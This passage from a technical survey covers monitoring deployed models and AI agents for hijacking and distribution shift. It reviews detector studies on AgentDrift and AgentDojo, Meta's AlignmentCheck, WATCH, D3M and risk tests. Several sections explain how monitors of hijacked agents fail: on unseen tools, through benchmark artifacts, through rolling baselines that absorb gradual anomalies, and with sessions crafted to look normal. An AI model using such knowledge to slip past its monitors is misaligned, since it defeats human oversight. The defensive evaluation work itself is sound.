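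No detector was best on every kind of data. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised, so it needs other defences. Many of the error bars are wide, and the differences between the best probes were not statistically significant even though Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of each design.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

A hijacked agent has to act through its tools, so its tool calls may reveal the hijack. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacks or other anomalies in records of agents' sessions. In test sets with both normal and anomalous cases, between 16% and 86% of cases were anomalous, and no evaluation varied this share. Only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on one threshold, such as AUROC. Six had no test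 on data from a second benchmark or source.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the anomalies in *TrajAD*, one of the eleven, from successful agent runs. They changed one step, for instance by adding a loop or a wrong tool call, and had a language model write the rest of the run. This told them where each anomaly began without manual labelling, and human reviewers agreed with the category of 96.2% of a sample of 500. Pairing each altered run with its original gave 63,484 runs, half of them anomalous.

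Testing on equal numbers of normal and anomalous runs is an efficient way to measure detection and false-alarm rates, but the detector's precision will be lower in deployment if anomalies are rarer there. Suppose a detector catches 80% of anomalies and flags 10% of normal runs. Its precision is 89% when half the runs are anomalous and 14% when only 2% are.

#### Rare attacks and hard negatives

Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own experiments, mainly on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. Their simplest detector used ten features of behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' replies. A second also used counts of how often the agent called each tool, and a third was a small neural network that took the sequence of tool names as input. Abbasi and colleagues trained all three on labelled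 attacks, set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, and did not adjust it on the test data.

The detector that combined behaviour with tool counts had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be only 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, it would be 0.004. The neural network had a higher AUROC of 0.936, and its precision at 2% prevalence would be 0.238, but it caught only 68% of the test attacks.

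These precisions also depend on which normal sessions are in the test. The combined detector flagged 12% of plainly harmless sessions and 39% of hard negatives. At the same 2% prevalence, its precision was 0.117 when all the normal sessions were plainly harmless and 0.039 when they were all hard negatives. The headline figure of 0.076 comes from a test set in which 27% of the normal sessions were hard negatives, and nobody knows whether that share matches a real deployment.

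#### Tools the detector has never seen

Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test data whose tool also appears in the training data. AUROC changed little on new tasks as long as the tools stayed the same. To change coverage alone, they hid randomly chosen tool names at test time.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-alarm rate, all known | False-alarm rate, none known |
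|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Neural network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |
| Neural network with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The ranking of the first three detectors reverses as coverage falls from 78% to 48%. The simplest detector can therefore be best for an agent that uses new tools in about half its calls.

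The cause is mostly inputs that never appeared in training. The neural network represents every unknown tool with the same set of numbers. No training session contained an unknown tool, so training never gave those numbers a useful meaning. At test time, they pushed the network strongly towards classifying normal sessions as attacks.

In the combined detector, a session with only new tools has a count of zero for every known tool. These zeros add the same large amount to every such session's score. Tools contributed that amount in only 11–15% of training sessions, so false alarms multiply. Adding a constant doesn't change how the sessions rank, but the ranking still gets worse because the weights on behaviour were fitted to work together with the tool counts and rank sessions less well on their own.

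Applying dropout to tool names during training largely fixes this. Abbasi and colleagues randomly replaced each name with "unknown" 20% of the time, so the network learned to handle unknown tools. As the table shows, this did not worsen the results when all the tools were known.

The reversal may be less common in practice. AgentDrift comes from a single language model, and its five domains share no tools, so every tool in a held-out domain is new to the detector. A similar test on recorded runs of real agents did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the two simpler detectors.

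#### Thresholds after a shift

Dropout does not solve every threshold problem. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a detector that encodes the text of each step with a pretrained language encoder, so a new tool name does not give the detector an untrained input. It flagged 0.1% of normal sessions in familiar domains but 5–11% of them in three held-out domains. In the other two held-out domains, it caught only 35% and 62% of attacks.

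The thresholds were recalibrated on 200 unlabelled sessions from each new domain to flag the same share of sessions as before. This reduced the combined detector's false-alarm rate from 50–72% to an average of 22–31%. But in a version of the test where 2% of sessions were attacks, the neural network then caught only 12–27% of the attacks. Recalibrating with unlabelled sessions can restore the number of alerts without correcting how a detector ranks sessions.

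#### A second benchmark

The hardest test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five language models as agents. After training on AgentDrift, no detector could distinguish AgentDojo's 2,294 hijacked runs from its 392 normal ones better than chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52). When Abbasi and colleagues trained the same kinds of detector on other AgentDojo tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.996. The runs therefore contained information that could separate the two groups, but the detectors trained on AgentDrift did not use it.

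High scores on a benchmark may partly reflect how the benchmark was built. A detector that read all the text had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, where each type of session has its own template. In its training sessions, "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless sessions and 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no normal run. Attackers can influence some of the features these detectors rely on, and the study did not test attackers who adapt to a detector.

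AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did transfer. It uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. With an open-weight Llama model and no training on either benchmark, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. But its standard alert rule flagged 17% of normal runs, which implies a precision of only 0.096 at 2% prevalence.

With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, precision rose to 0.320 on AgentDojo but was only 0.054 on AgentDrift. Meta had already evaluated the monitor's instructions on AgentDojo, so those results may be somewhat optimistic. They suggest that judging an action against the request transfers better than learning one benchmark's patterns, though one pair of benchmarks isn't enough to establish this.

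### Splitting the data and fixing the threshold

The coding agent's operator could start by splitting sessions by date, fitting the line to those from March, setting the threshold on those from April, and testing on those from May and June. This test would include only the shifts that occurred in those two months. That may be too short a period to reveal a failure, since several of the AnoShift detectors still worked up to three years after training and then failed.

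The operator can simulate shifts that haven't happened yet by holding out whole groups, such as all the sessions from one team, in one programming language or with one tool. It helps to record how much the test data in each split differs from the reference data, for example by reporting tool coverage and the range of task sizes.

A random hold-out from March is still useful for comparison, because if the alarm does badly there too, the shift is not the main problem. The operator can also fit a new line to some of the held-out group's sessions and test it on the rest. If the new line works and the old one doesn't, calls and files are still related in that group, but differently. If neither works, the operator needs different quantities for that group.

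The threshold has to stay fixed once the test begins. In the curved example with seven-file tasks, normal sessions average 3.2 calls above the line, with a standard deviation of about 5.55 instead of 5. An operator who adjusted the threshold on the test sessions would move it from 15 calls to 3.2 + 3 × 5.55, or about 19.9, and report a false-alarm rate of one in 741. The deployed alarm, still at 15 calls, would flag about one normal session in 60. If the operator does change the threshold after seeing the results, the new one has to be tested on fresh data.

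### Realistic normal sessions and seeded anomalies

The normal test sessions should include legitimate work that looks suspicious. For the coding agent, this might be a session with an unreliable test that the agent must rerun many times. Suppose such sessions average 8 calls above the line, with the usual standard deviation of 5, and make up 5% of normal sessions. The alarm flags 8% of them. Among 10,000 sessions with 10 anomalies that each add 20 calls, false alarms rise from 13.5 to about 53, and precision falls from 38% to 14%.

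Real anomalies are usually too rare for the operator to measure a detection rate, so the operator has to add artificial ones. One way is to run the agent on each of a set of ordinary tasks twice in an isolated environment, once as normal and once with a harmless planted instruction, so that the two sessions differ only in the instruction. If the anomalous sessions came from a different generator or template, a detector could learn to recognise the template, as happened with AgentDrift.

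The seeded anomalies should vary in kind and size. The coding agent's alarm catches 16% of anomalies that add 10 calls, 84% of those that add 20 and 99.9% of those that add 30. A single average detection rate would mostly reflect the operator's mix of anomalies, so it is better to report each size separately. The anomalies should also be added to the shifted data, because an update that makes the agent more efficient can hide them.

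A test set can contain far more anomalies than real traffic does. The operator measures the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, then calculates precision at several stated prevalences, such as one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. This uses the data better than discarding anomalies until their share of the test set is realistic. Abbasi and colleagues discarded anomalies in an earlier version of their study, and one confidence interval was about two and a half times as wide as in the later version.

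### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the alarm catches all 100 seeded anomalies. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)¹⁰⁰. For a miss rate of 3%, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score on 100 anomalies is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a long-run miss rate of about 3%.

If a detector catches all n seeded anomalies in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, an operator needs about 300 seeded anomalies with no misses, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000.

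The rule applies to false alarms too. To show that the false-alarm rate is no higher than one in 741, the operator would need about 2,200 normal sessions without a false alarm. But an alarm with exactly that rate would raise three false alarms on average in that many sessions, so it has only a 5% chance of passing. Unless the alarm's true rate is well below the target, the operator needs many more sessions.

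When the alarm misses some anomalies, the operator can calculate an ordinary confidence interval for the detection rate. If the alarm catches 84 of 100 anomalies, the 95% interval is about 76% to 90%.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If the 100 anomalies are five near-identical copies of each of 20 planted instructions, the test may contain little more information than one with 20 anomalies. If the detector caught all 20, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 14%. Abbasi and colleagues allowed for this in their AgentDojo experiments by calculating intervals from 117 groups of runs, with all the runs on one user task in the same group.

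## Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

With enough data, a test for any change will find one, because no two months of real use are exactly alike. Suppose the average task given to the invented coding agent grows from 3 named files to 3.1. An ordinary test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 3,500 sessions from before the change and 3,500 from after it, and is almost certain to detect it with 20,000 of each. But the shift is harmless if the fitted line is right at every task size, because the residuals don't change and the alarm at 15 calls still flags one normal session in 741.

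*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between observing a change and judging whether it matters. A statistical test can detect a change in the data or the model, but whether that change matters depends on the application that uses the model's outputs. For example, a recommendation model's measured accuracy can stay the same while its users become less satisfied. In the 94 sources reviewed, tools largely automated observing a system and reporting problems, while people still did much of the investigation and response. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live production.

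To judge harm, the operator needs a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. For the coding agent, the loss could be 1 if a human reviewer of the session finds the work wrong and 0 otherwise. The reviewer's verdict is the label, and the average loss is the risk. A shift is harmful if it raises the risk by more than the operator will tolerate.

### Tests for any change

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019), an influential early comparison of shift detectors, tested methods that detect shifts without labels. Each method compressed every image into a few numbers, then tested statistically whether the old and new numbers came from the same distribution. The paper compared several ways of compressing the images on many simulated shifts, such as added noise, rotated images and missing classes, in two standard image datasets. The table shows the share of simulated shifts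 that four of the methods detected at the 5% significance level.

| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities from the deployed classifier, tested separately | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Output of an untrained neural network, tested jointly | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels, tested separately | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| A second classifier trained to tell old images from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

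The first method did best overall, and it is convenient because it uses class probabilities that an operator's classifier already produces. Shifts were much harder to detect when they affected few of the images. With 100 new images, the first method detected 64% of shifts that affected every image and 25% of those that affected one in ten.

Some of the detected shifts were harmless. The COIL-100 dataset contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. When the old images showed one half of the rotation and the new images the other half, the tests detected a clear difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. The tests also found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers usually treat as randomly split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

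These tests compare images or classifier outputs without using the true labels, so their p-values don't directly measure accuracy. To look for harm, Rabanser and colleagues selected the images that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently called new, then checked the deployed model's answers on them against the true labels. This separated harmful from harmless shifts in their experiments and needed far fewer labels than there were images. But the selected images aren't a random sample, so the model's accuracy on them may differ from its accuracy on all the new data.

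### WATCH

A monitor can also try to allow for a change in the inputs and raise an alarm only for what that change doesn't explain. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this with a version of the conformal test martingale, in which an imaginary gambler bets that p-values will not be evenly distributed. Instead of weighting every calibration score equally, as an ordinary conformal p-value does, WATCH gives more weight to scores from inputs that have become more common.

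The weight is proportional to the density ratio, which is how common an input is now divided by how common it was in the reference data. If the coding agent's average task grows from three files to four and the standard deviation stays at 1.5, the ratio is 0.33 for a one-file task, 0.80 for a three-file task and 3.0 for a six-file task. WATCH then ranks the residuals of new sessions mainly against those of larger tasks. If residuals have always been more scattered on larger tasks, the new ones will look ordinary.

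WATCH works as follows:

1. One gambler bets on scores that depend on the outcome, such as residuals. A second bets on the inputs alone, using each input's distance from its nearest neighbour.
2. When the second gambler's capital passes a threshold, WATCH stops adding new cases to the calibration data. It trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and uses the result to estimate the density ratio.
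3. The first gambler continues with weighted p-values, and WATCH raises an alarm if that gambler's capital reaches a limit, such as 100.
4. If the second gambler has not detected a change by then, WATCH attributes the alarm to concept shift. If both have, it attributes the alarm to a covariate shift too extreme to adjust for.

With a limit of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1% if the relationship between inputs and outcomes is unchanged, the density ratio is correct, and the p-values are independent of each other. Prinster and colleagues first published their general theorem without a condition needed for this independence, and added it after finding a counterexample with three observations. The condition is that each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. They say it holds automatically for the covariate shifts that WATCH tests,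 so their experiments are unaffected.

WATCH has to estimate the density ratio, and a bad estimate can set off the alarm even if the shift is harmless. The estimate becomes less useful as the inputs move away from the reference data, because a few calibration scores receive most of the weight. This concentration is commonly measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each score. With 200 calibration sessions, the effective sample size is about 128 if the average task grows to four files, 34 for five files and 4 for six. If the average grows to seven files, one or two sessions receive most of the weight, and reweighting cannot make up for the missing data.

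In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues shifted the inputs in data from a survey of medical spending after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The model's 90% prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, so the shift was harmless by that measure. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm anyway, but their method, WATCH, adapted to the shift and raised none. In another experiment, they brightened some of the images in CIFAR-10. Mild brightening of fewer than half the images set off the ordinary martingale but not WATCH. WATCH did raise an alarm when 70% of the images were severely brightened.

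WATCH suits the coding agent's baseline because the log contains the number of tool calls for every session, whereas the outcomes needed to check a model that predicts illness arrive only later. The diagnosis in the fourth step can be wrong. If a new model needs fewer calls per file and users respond by giving it bigger tasks, both gamblers may detect a change, in which case WATCH would report only an extreme covariate shift.

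Prinster and colleagues treat concept shift as generally harmful, an assumption that is less convincing for a coding agent. The new file-reading tool, for example, changes the number of calls per file, but the agent's work may be as good as before.

### D3M

When labels are unavailable, an operator can check whether other plausible models give the same answers as the deployed one. For example, a straight line and the slightly curved relationship described earlier fit the coding agent's 200 reference sessions almost equally well. Their predictions differ by 0.45 calls for a three-file task but by 2.75 calls for a seven-file task. This disagreement shows that the answer for larger tasks is uncertain given the reference data, but not which model is right.

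Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this idea into a method called D3M. It has three stages:

1. Train a classifier whose last layer produces a probability distribution over the scores for each class instead of a single set of scores. Sampling from this distribution gives many alternative predictions for the same input.
2. Draw a batch of familiar inputs held back from training, and find how often each set of alternative predictions disagrees with the classifier's main prediction. Record the highest disagreement rate, and repeat with many batches to learn how much it normally varies.
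3. After deployment, calculate the same number for a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it is above, for example, 90% of the recorded values.

The third stage needs neither labels nor the original training data, which may be private or too large to store with the deployed model. If the input distribution has not shifted, about 10% of batches give a false alarm at that setting.

The table shows how often D3M and Detectron, an earlier disagreement-based method, detected three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The datasets are CIFAR-10.1, heart-disease data from patients at different hospitals, and Camelyon17, the tumour-recognition task with slides from a new hospital.

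| Shifted data | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Camelyon17 | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

Detectron usually did better than D3M, but it needs the training data and must train more models during monitoring. D3M's results also varied a lot between runs. On 50 heart-disease patients, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

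To test whether D3M ignores harmless shifts, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell in later years, and D3M gave few false alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell and D3M detected the shift. These results are encouraging, but they come from one set of hospital records, which is limited evidence that a method can separate harmful from harmless shifts in general.

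#### What the proofs cover

The formal guarantees apply to an idealised version of D3M. This version handles only two classes, assumes that the correct answer for each input never changes, and searches every model that performs well on the training data, whereas the real method samples a limited number of them. Given enough data, the idealised version reliably detects deterioration if the highest disagreement rate is greater on new inputs than on familiar ones.

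The deployed model's performance can also deteriorate without this increase. If the model was poorly trained, some alternative models may already disagree with it often on familiar data, so their disagreement on new data doesn't exceed the recorded maximum. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detection rate is then about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many inputs the operator collects.

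The D3M paper also gives a condition under which greater disagreement implies greater error, but no real shift can satisfy it. The disagreement rate must rise by at least twice the permitted size of the shift plus twice the model's error. The paper measures the size of the shift by total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. Disagreement between two models is itself an event, so its rate can't rise by more than that distance. The proof in the other direction still works. If the model's error rises and the correct rule is among the alternatives, that rule must disagree with the model more often. An alarm from D3M is best read as a warning that the training data don't determine the answers to the new inputs.

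### Why some labels are necessary

Suppose the company changes its coding standards, and reviewers now reject work they would have accepted last month. Users give the coding agent the same tasks, and it makes the same calls and writes the same code. The share of unacceptable work rises, but nothing in the unlabelled log changes. This is another case of the identifiability limit, since any detector that uses only the log has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate.

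Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) conclude in *MLDEMON* that a change in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy. Even a harmful change that affects the inputs may be undetectable in practice when the inputs are complex, such as images, because detecting it would require too many samples.

Ginart and colleagues prove that asking an expert for labels only when the inputs look unusual can't provide a useful worst-case guarantee with any input detector, because the expert may never see the cases that went wrong. Their alternative, MLDemon, ranks the current anomaly score among all earlier scores and requests labels more often when the rank is high. It also sets a maximum interval between labels, so checks continue even if the anomaly score is useless.

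The maximum interval between labelled batches depends on how fast the data can change. If accuracy can change by at most 0.1 percentage points per session, an estimate from 50 sessions ago can be out of date by at most 5 points, in addition to its sampling error. Ginart and colleagues assume such gradual change in their proofs. The assumption is reasonable for a slow change in users' habits but not for a software update, which can change accuracy from one session to the next. An operator could label an extra batch after every update to detect these sudden changes.

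On eight streams of 1,000 to 20,000 cases, including spam filtering, weather prediction and face recognition, MLDemon generally estimated accuracy better than two simpler policies given the same number of labels. One policy requested labels at fixed intervals, and the other requested them only after an input alarm. The alarm-based policy usually did better than fixed intervals but was sometimes much worse.

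### Testing the running risk

Once some labels are available, the operator can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas published a sequential test in 2022. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes that test and extends it to use fewer labels.

The test concerns the running risk, which is the average of the true risks at every step since deployment. The null hypothesis is that the running risk never exceeds the reference risk by more than a tolerance ε. The test has three parts:

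1. Use labelled reference data to calculate an upper limit U for the reference risk.
2. After each new batch of labels, calculate a lower limit L for the running risk. This limit has to hold at every step at once, because the operator checks it repeatedly.
3. Raise an alarm when L is greater than U + ε.

If U has a 5% chance of being too low and L has a 5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. The losses must lie between 0 and 1 and the labelled cases must be random samples, but the test assumes nothing about how the data shift.

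Suppose staff judge the agent's work in the 200 trusted sessions and find ten failures, so the estimated reference risk is 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1, gives a margin of

√(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 200)) = 0.087

The upper limit is therefore 13.7%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the test raises an alarm only when L exceeds 18.7%. A limit designed for yes-or-no outcomes would be about 8%, which would lower the alarm threshold to about 13%. To detect small increases in risk, the operator therefore needs plenty of labelled reference data as well as new labels.

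The running risk also responds slowly to a late change. If the agent fails in 5% of its first 1,000 sessions and 25% of those after, the running risk takes another 333 sessions to pass 10%. If the change comes after 10,000 sessions, it takes 3,333. The operator can restart the average after each known update, but every restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

#### Adding labels from a model

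Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of human labels by having a second model judge many unlabelled cases. At each step, their method estimates the risk as

η × (model-judged loss on unlabelled cases) + (true loss on labelled cases) − η × (model-judged loss on labelled cases)

where each loss is an average and η controls how much the estimate relies on the second model. Suppose η = 1 and a second model judges 12% of 1,500 coding sessions to be failures. In another 100 sessions, it finds ten failures and staff find eight. The model's rate is 2 percentage points too high on the sessions that staff checked, so the estimated risk is 12% + 8% − 10% = 10%.

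The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is bad, as long as the labelled cases are random and the operator chooses η from earlier data. A bad model simply provides little benefit. With the best η, the variance of the estimate is the variance from human labels alone multiplied by

1 − ρ² × N / (n + N)

where n is the number of labelled cases, N is the number of unlabelled ones, and ρ is the correlation between the true and model-judged losses. With 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, a correlation of 0.7 nearly halves the variance, which is worth almost as much as doubling the human labels. A correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 8%.

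Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. The true running risk passed the tolerance at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, the test with human labels alone raised one at about step 800, and a method without labels never did.

In another experiment, a small language model began receiving harder questions at step 200, and its running risk passed the tolerance at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the combined labels and step 530 with human labels alone. It came earlier when the second model, which acted as the judge, was better. With η adjusted over time, the alarm came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 as the judge, compared with step 509 for a much smaller model.

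The gains are useful but fairly modest. The default settings also allow a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would delay detection. In a test on language-model answers with no harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target.

#### Risk or any change in the scores

Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests after a concept shift in three datasets. The loss was whether a prediction interval missed the true value, and the tolerance was zero. The table shows the average number of cases before an alarm. In the first pair of columns, each method had at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm. In the second pair, each had an average of at least 20,000 cases before a false alarm.

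| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Risk test, 1% limit | WATCH, run length | Risk test, run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast under the 1% limit, but the gap was small or absent on two datasets when the guarantee was on run length. WATCH uses the size of every residual, whereas the risk test records only whether each interval missed. The extra speed is valuable if any change in the residuals matters, but if only missed intervals matter, the risk test has the advantage that its alarm is direct evidence of harm.

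### Diagnosing an alarm

Suppose a CUSUM shows that the coding agent's average residual has risen. The operator can start with the cheapest checks and read logs last.

The operator first checks for measurement and version changes by counting the tool calls in a few raw logs by hand, comparing the counts with the recorded numbers, and looking for updates to the model, system prompt, tools or logging code around the date of the change. Rerunning 50 of the trusted tasks on the current version also helps. If these runs average 4 calls above the fitted baseline, the agent or its tools have changed, because the tasks are the same as before.

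Next, the operator compares the new inputs with the reference range. If half the new sessions name seven or more files, and the baseline was fitted on almost no sessions that large, the residuals for those sessions are weak evidence. The operator should set them aside and collect trusted data for tasks of that size.

For the remaining sessions, the operator compares old and new residuals within matched groups, such as tasks from the same team, in the same programming language and with the same number of files. The table shows how the average residual would change in three earlier examples.

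| Cause | Change for 3-file tasks | Change for 6-file tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Larger tasks expose a slight curve | 0 | 0 |
| A new file-reading tool needs six calls per file | +6 | +12 |
| An unrecorded type of task becomes more common | +4 | +4 |

If the residuals within each group are unchanged, the mix of tasks explains the alarm, and the operator should correct the shape of the baseline. If they have changed, something else is different, though it could still be a property of the tasks that was not recorded. The comparison is less precise for sizes that are rare in the reference data, which contain about 50 three-file sessions but only about eight six-file ones, so the old averages have standard errors of 0.7 and 1.8 calls respectively.

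These checks can locate a change without showing whether it is harmful. A new tool and a compromised software package could both add two calls per file. As a last step, people therefore read and label the sessions that set off the alarm and a random sample of all sessions. If about 5% of the agent's work is wrong, a random sample of 400 sessions estimates that share to within about 2 percentage points. The operator can then compare the estimate with the reference risk.

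### Why labelling only flagged cases fails

Labels for flagged sessions are enough to estimate precision. Suppose the alarm at 15 calls flags 22 of 10,000 sessions, and reviewers find that eight were hijacked. The precision is 8/22, or 36%. The detection rate is

8 / (8 + number of hijacked sessions the alarm missed)

and the flagged sessions contain no information about the second number. If the alarm missed two hijacked sessions, the detection rate is 80%. If it missed 200, the rate is 4%. The reviewers would read the same 22 logs in both cases.

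A random sample of the other 9,978 sessions can distinguish these cases, but it has to be large. If reviewers read 300 and find no hijacking, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1%, or about 100 missed sessions. The detection rate could then be as low as 7%. To show that it is at least 50%, they would have to read about 3,700 unflagged logs and find no hijacking. Estimating the detection rate for known kinds of attack takes less work with seeded anomalies. The random sample is most useful for finding large problems that the alarm misses completely. If 5% of the unflagged sessions were hijacked, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 hijacked sessions.

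Reviewers can get more from the same effort by sampling some groups more heavily. In the earlier example with ten anomalies, about 49 sessions were between 12.5 and 15 calls above the line, and they contained on average 0.9 of the 1.6 anomalies that the alarm missed. The operator could read all of these sessions and a random 3% of those below them. Each hijacked session found in the 3% sample would then count as about 33 in the estimate, because only about one in 33 of the lower sessions was read.

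Every session, even an ordinary-looking one, needs some chance of being selected for review. The intruder who named 12 files and made exactly 54 calls had a residual of zero, so a reviewer who reads only sessions with high residuals would never find that one. Zhang and colleagues' method has the same requirement. If staff label only flagged sessions, the correction is based on the second model's errors in unusual sessions but applied to all the others, so the estimated risk is no longer right on average.

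## Updating the baseline without absorbing anomalies

Operators have to update the baseline even when a shift is harmless. The hypothetical coding agent's line, 6 + 4x, stops being useful once a new file-reading tool raises the calls per file to six. A fixed baseline becomes outdated like this whenever the agent, its tools or its tasks change. A rolling baseline, which the operator keeps re-estimating from recent sessions, stays current, but it also absorbs any unnoticed anomalies in those sessions.

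### What each way of updating assumes

The most direct method is to refit the line after a known change, using only later sessions. This assumes that the operator knows the date of the change and that the new sessions are normal. New data are also scarce at first. After 50 sessions, the height of the new line still has a standard error of 0.7 calls. The operator can collect data before release by running the 200 trusted tasks on the new version in an isolated environment. No outsider can influence those sessions, though the tasks may no longer resemble what users ask for.

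Refitting is also the right response to only some causes of an anomaly. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes an online shop where page visits from younger users suddenly drop. If a marketing campaign has temporarily brought in more older shoppers, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, the model needs retraining. If a change in the data format has corrupted the log, the log needs repair, because refitting would build the fault into the baseline.

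A sliding window uses only the latest sessions, such as the last 200. It assumes that the relationship hardly changes within the window and that the window contains few anomalies. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, forecast stock-market volatility from the last 1,250 trading days, about five years, because market changes can make a model fitted over a longer period inaccurate.

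Exponential weighting lets old sessions fade gradually. If the operator keeps the slope at four calls per file and updates only the intercept, a weight of 0.01 gives

new intercept = 0.99 × old intercept + 0.01 × (y − 4x)

This is about as precise as an average of the last 199 sessions, and it lags behind a steady change by about as much as a 200-session window. It makes assumptions similar to those of a window, but a bad session never drops out completely.

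Importance weighting, which WATCH uses, reweights the old reference data to match the new inputs. Because it takes only the inputs from new sessions, a hijacked session's extra calls can't enter the baseline. But as Gibbs and Candès point out, it requires the relationship between inputs and outcomes to stay the same, and the density ratio to be known or estimated very accurately. It can therefore adapt to larger tasks but not to a new tool.

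The estimate can also fail without warning. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found that the density-ratio step collapsed for three of four classifiers when it used high-dimensional embeddings. Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong measured this improvement on only one of five types of shift.

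### What a rolling baseline absorbs

Suppose the coding agent's tool use rises by 0.05 calls per session, and the operator updates the intercept with a weight of 0.01. Each session adds 0.05 calls to the gap between the agent's behaviour and the baseline, and each update closes 1% of the gap. The gap stops growing at 0.05/0.01 = 5 calls, when these amounts are equal. The table compares this with a fixed baseline, with the alarm set at 15 calls in both cases.

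| Sessions since the rise began | Mean residual, fixed | Sessions flagged, fixed | Mean residual, rolling | Sessions flagged, rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.3% | 3.2 | 0.9% |
| 300 | 15 | 50% | 4.8 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | nearly all | 5.0 | 2.3% |
| 1,300, if the rise stops at 1,000 | 50 | nearly all | 0.2 | 0.2% |

After 1,000 sessions, a three-file task takes 68 calls instead of 18, but the rolling alarm flags only about one session in 44. If the rise then stops, the alarm rate soon falls almost to normal even though the task still takes 68 calls, because the rolling residual measures how fast behaviour is changing. The fixed residual measures the total change from the original baseline.

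A CUSUM on the rolling residuals would still detect a steady excess of 5 calls after about ten sessions. But if tool use rose by only 0.01 calls each session, the mean rolling residual would settle at 1 call, and the CUSUM would take about 200 sessions on average to raise an alarm.

Leaving flagged sessions out of the updates hardly helps. With the original rise of 0.05 calls per session, the mean residual would settle at about 5.5 calls instead of 5, because nearly all the affected sessions stay below the alarm threshold.

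### Adaptive conformal inference

An operator can also keep the baseline fixed and adapt the alarm threshold. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* introduced a simple way to do this for forecasts that give a range meant to contain the true value a chosen share of the time, such as 99%. For the coding agent, a value outside the range corresponds to an alarm.

Let α be the target share of sessions to flag and α_t the p-value below which session t is flagged. Let err_t be 1 if the session is flagged and 0 if it isn't. After each session, the method sets

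α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

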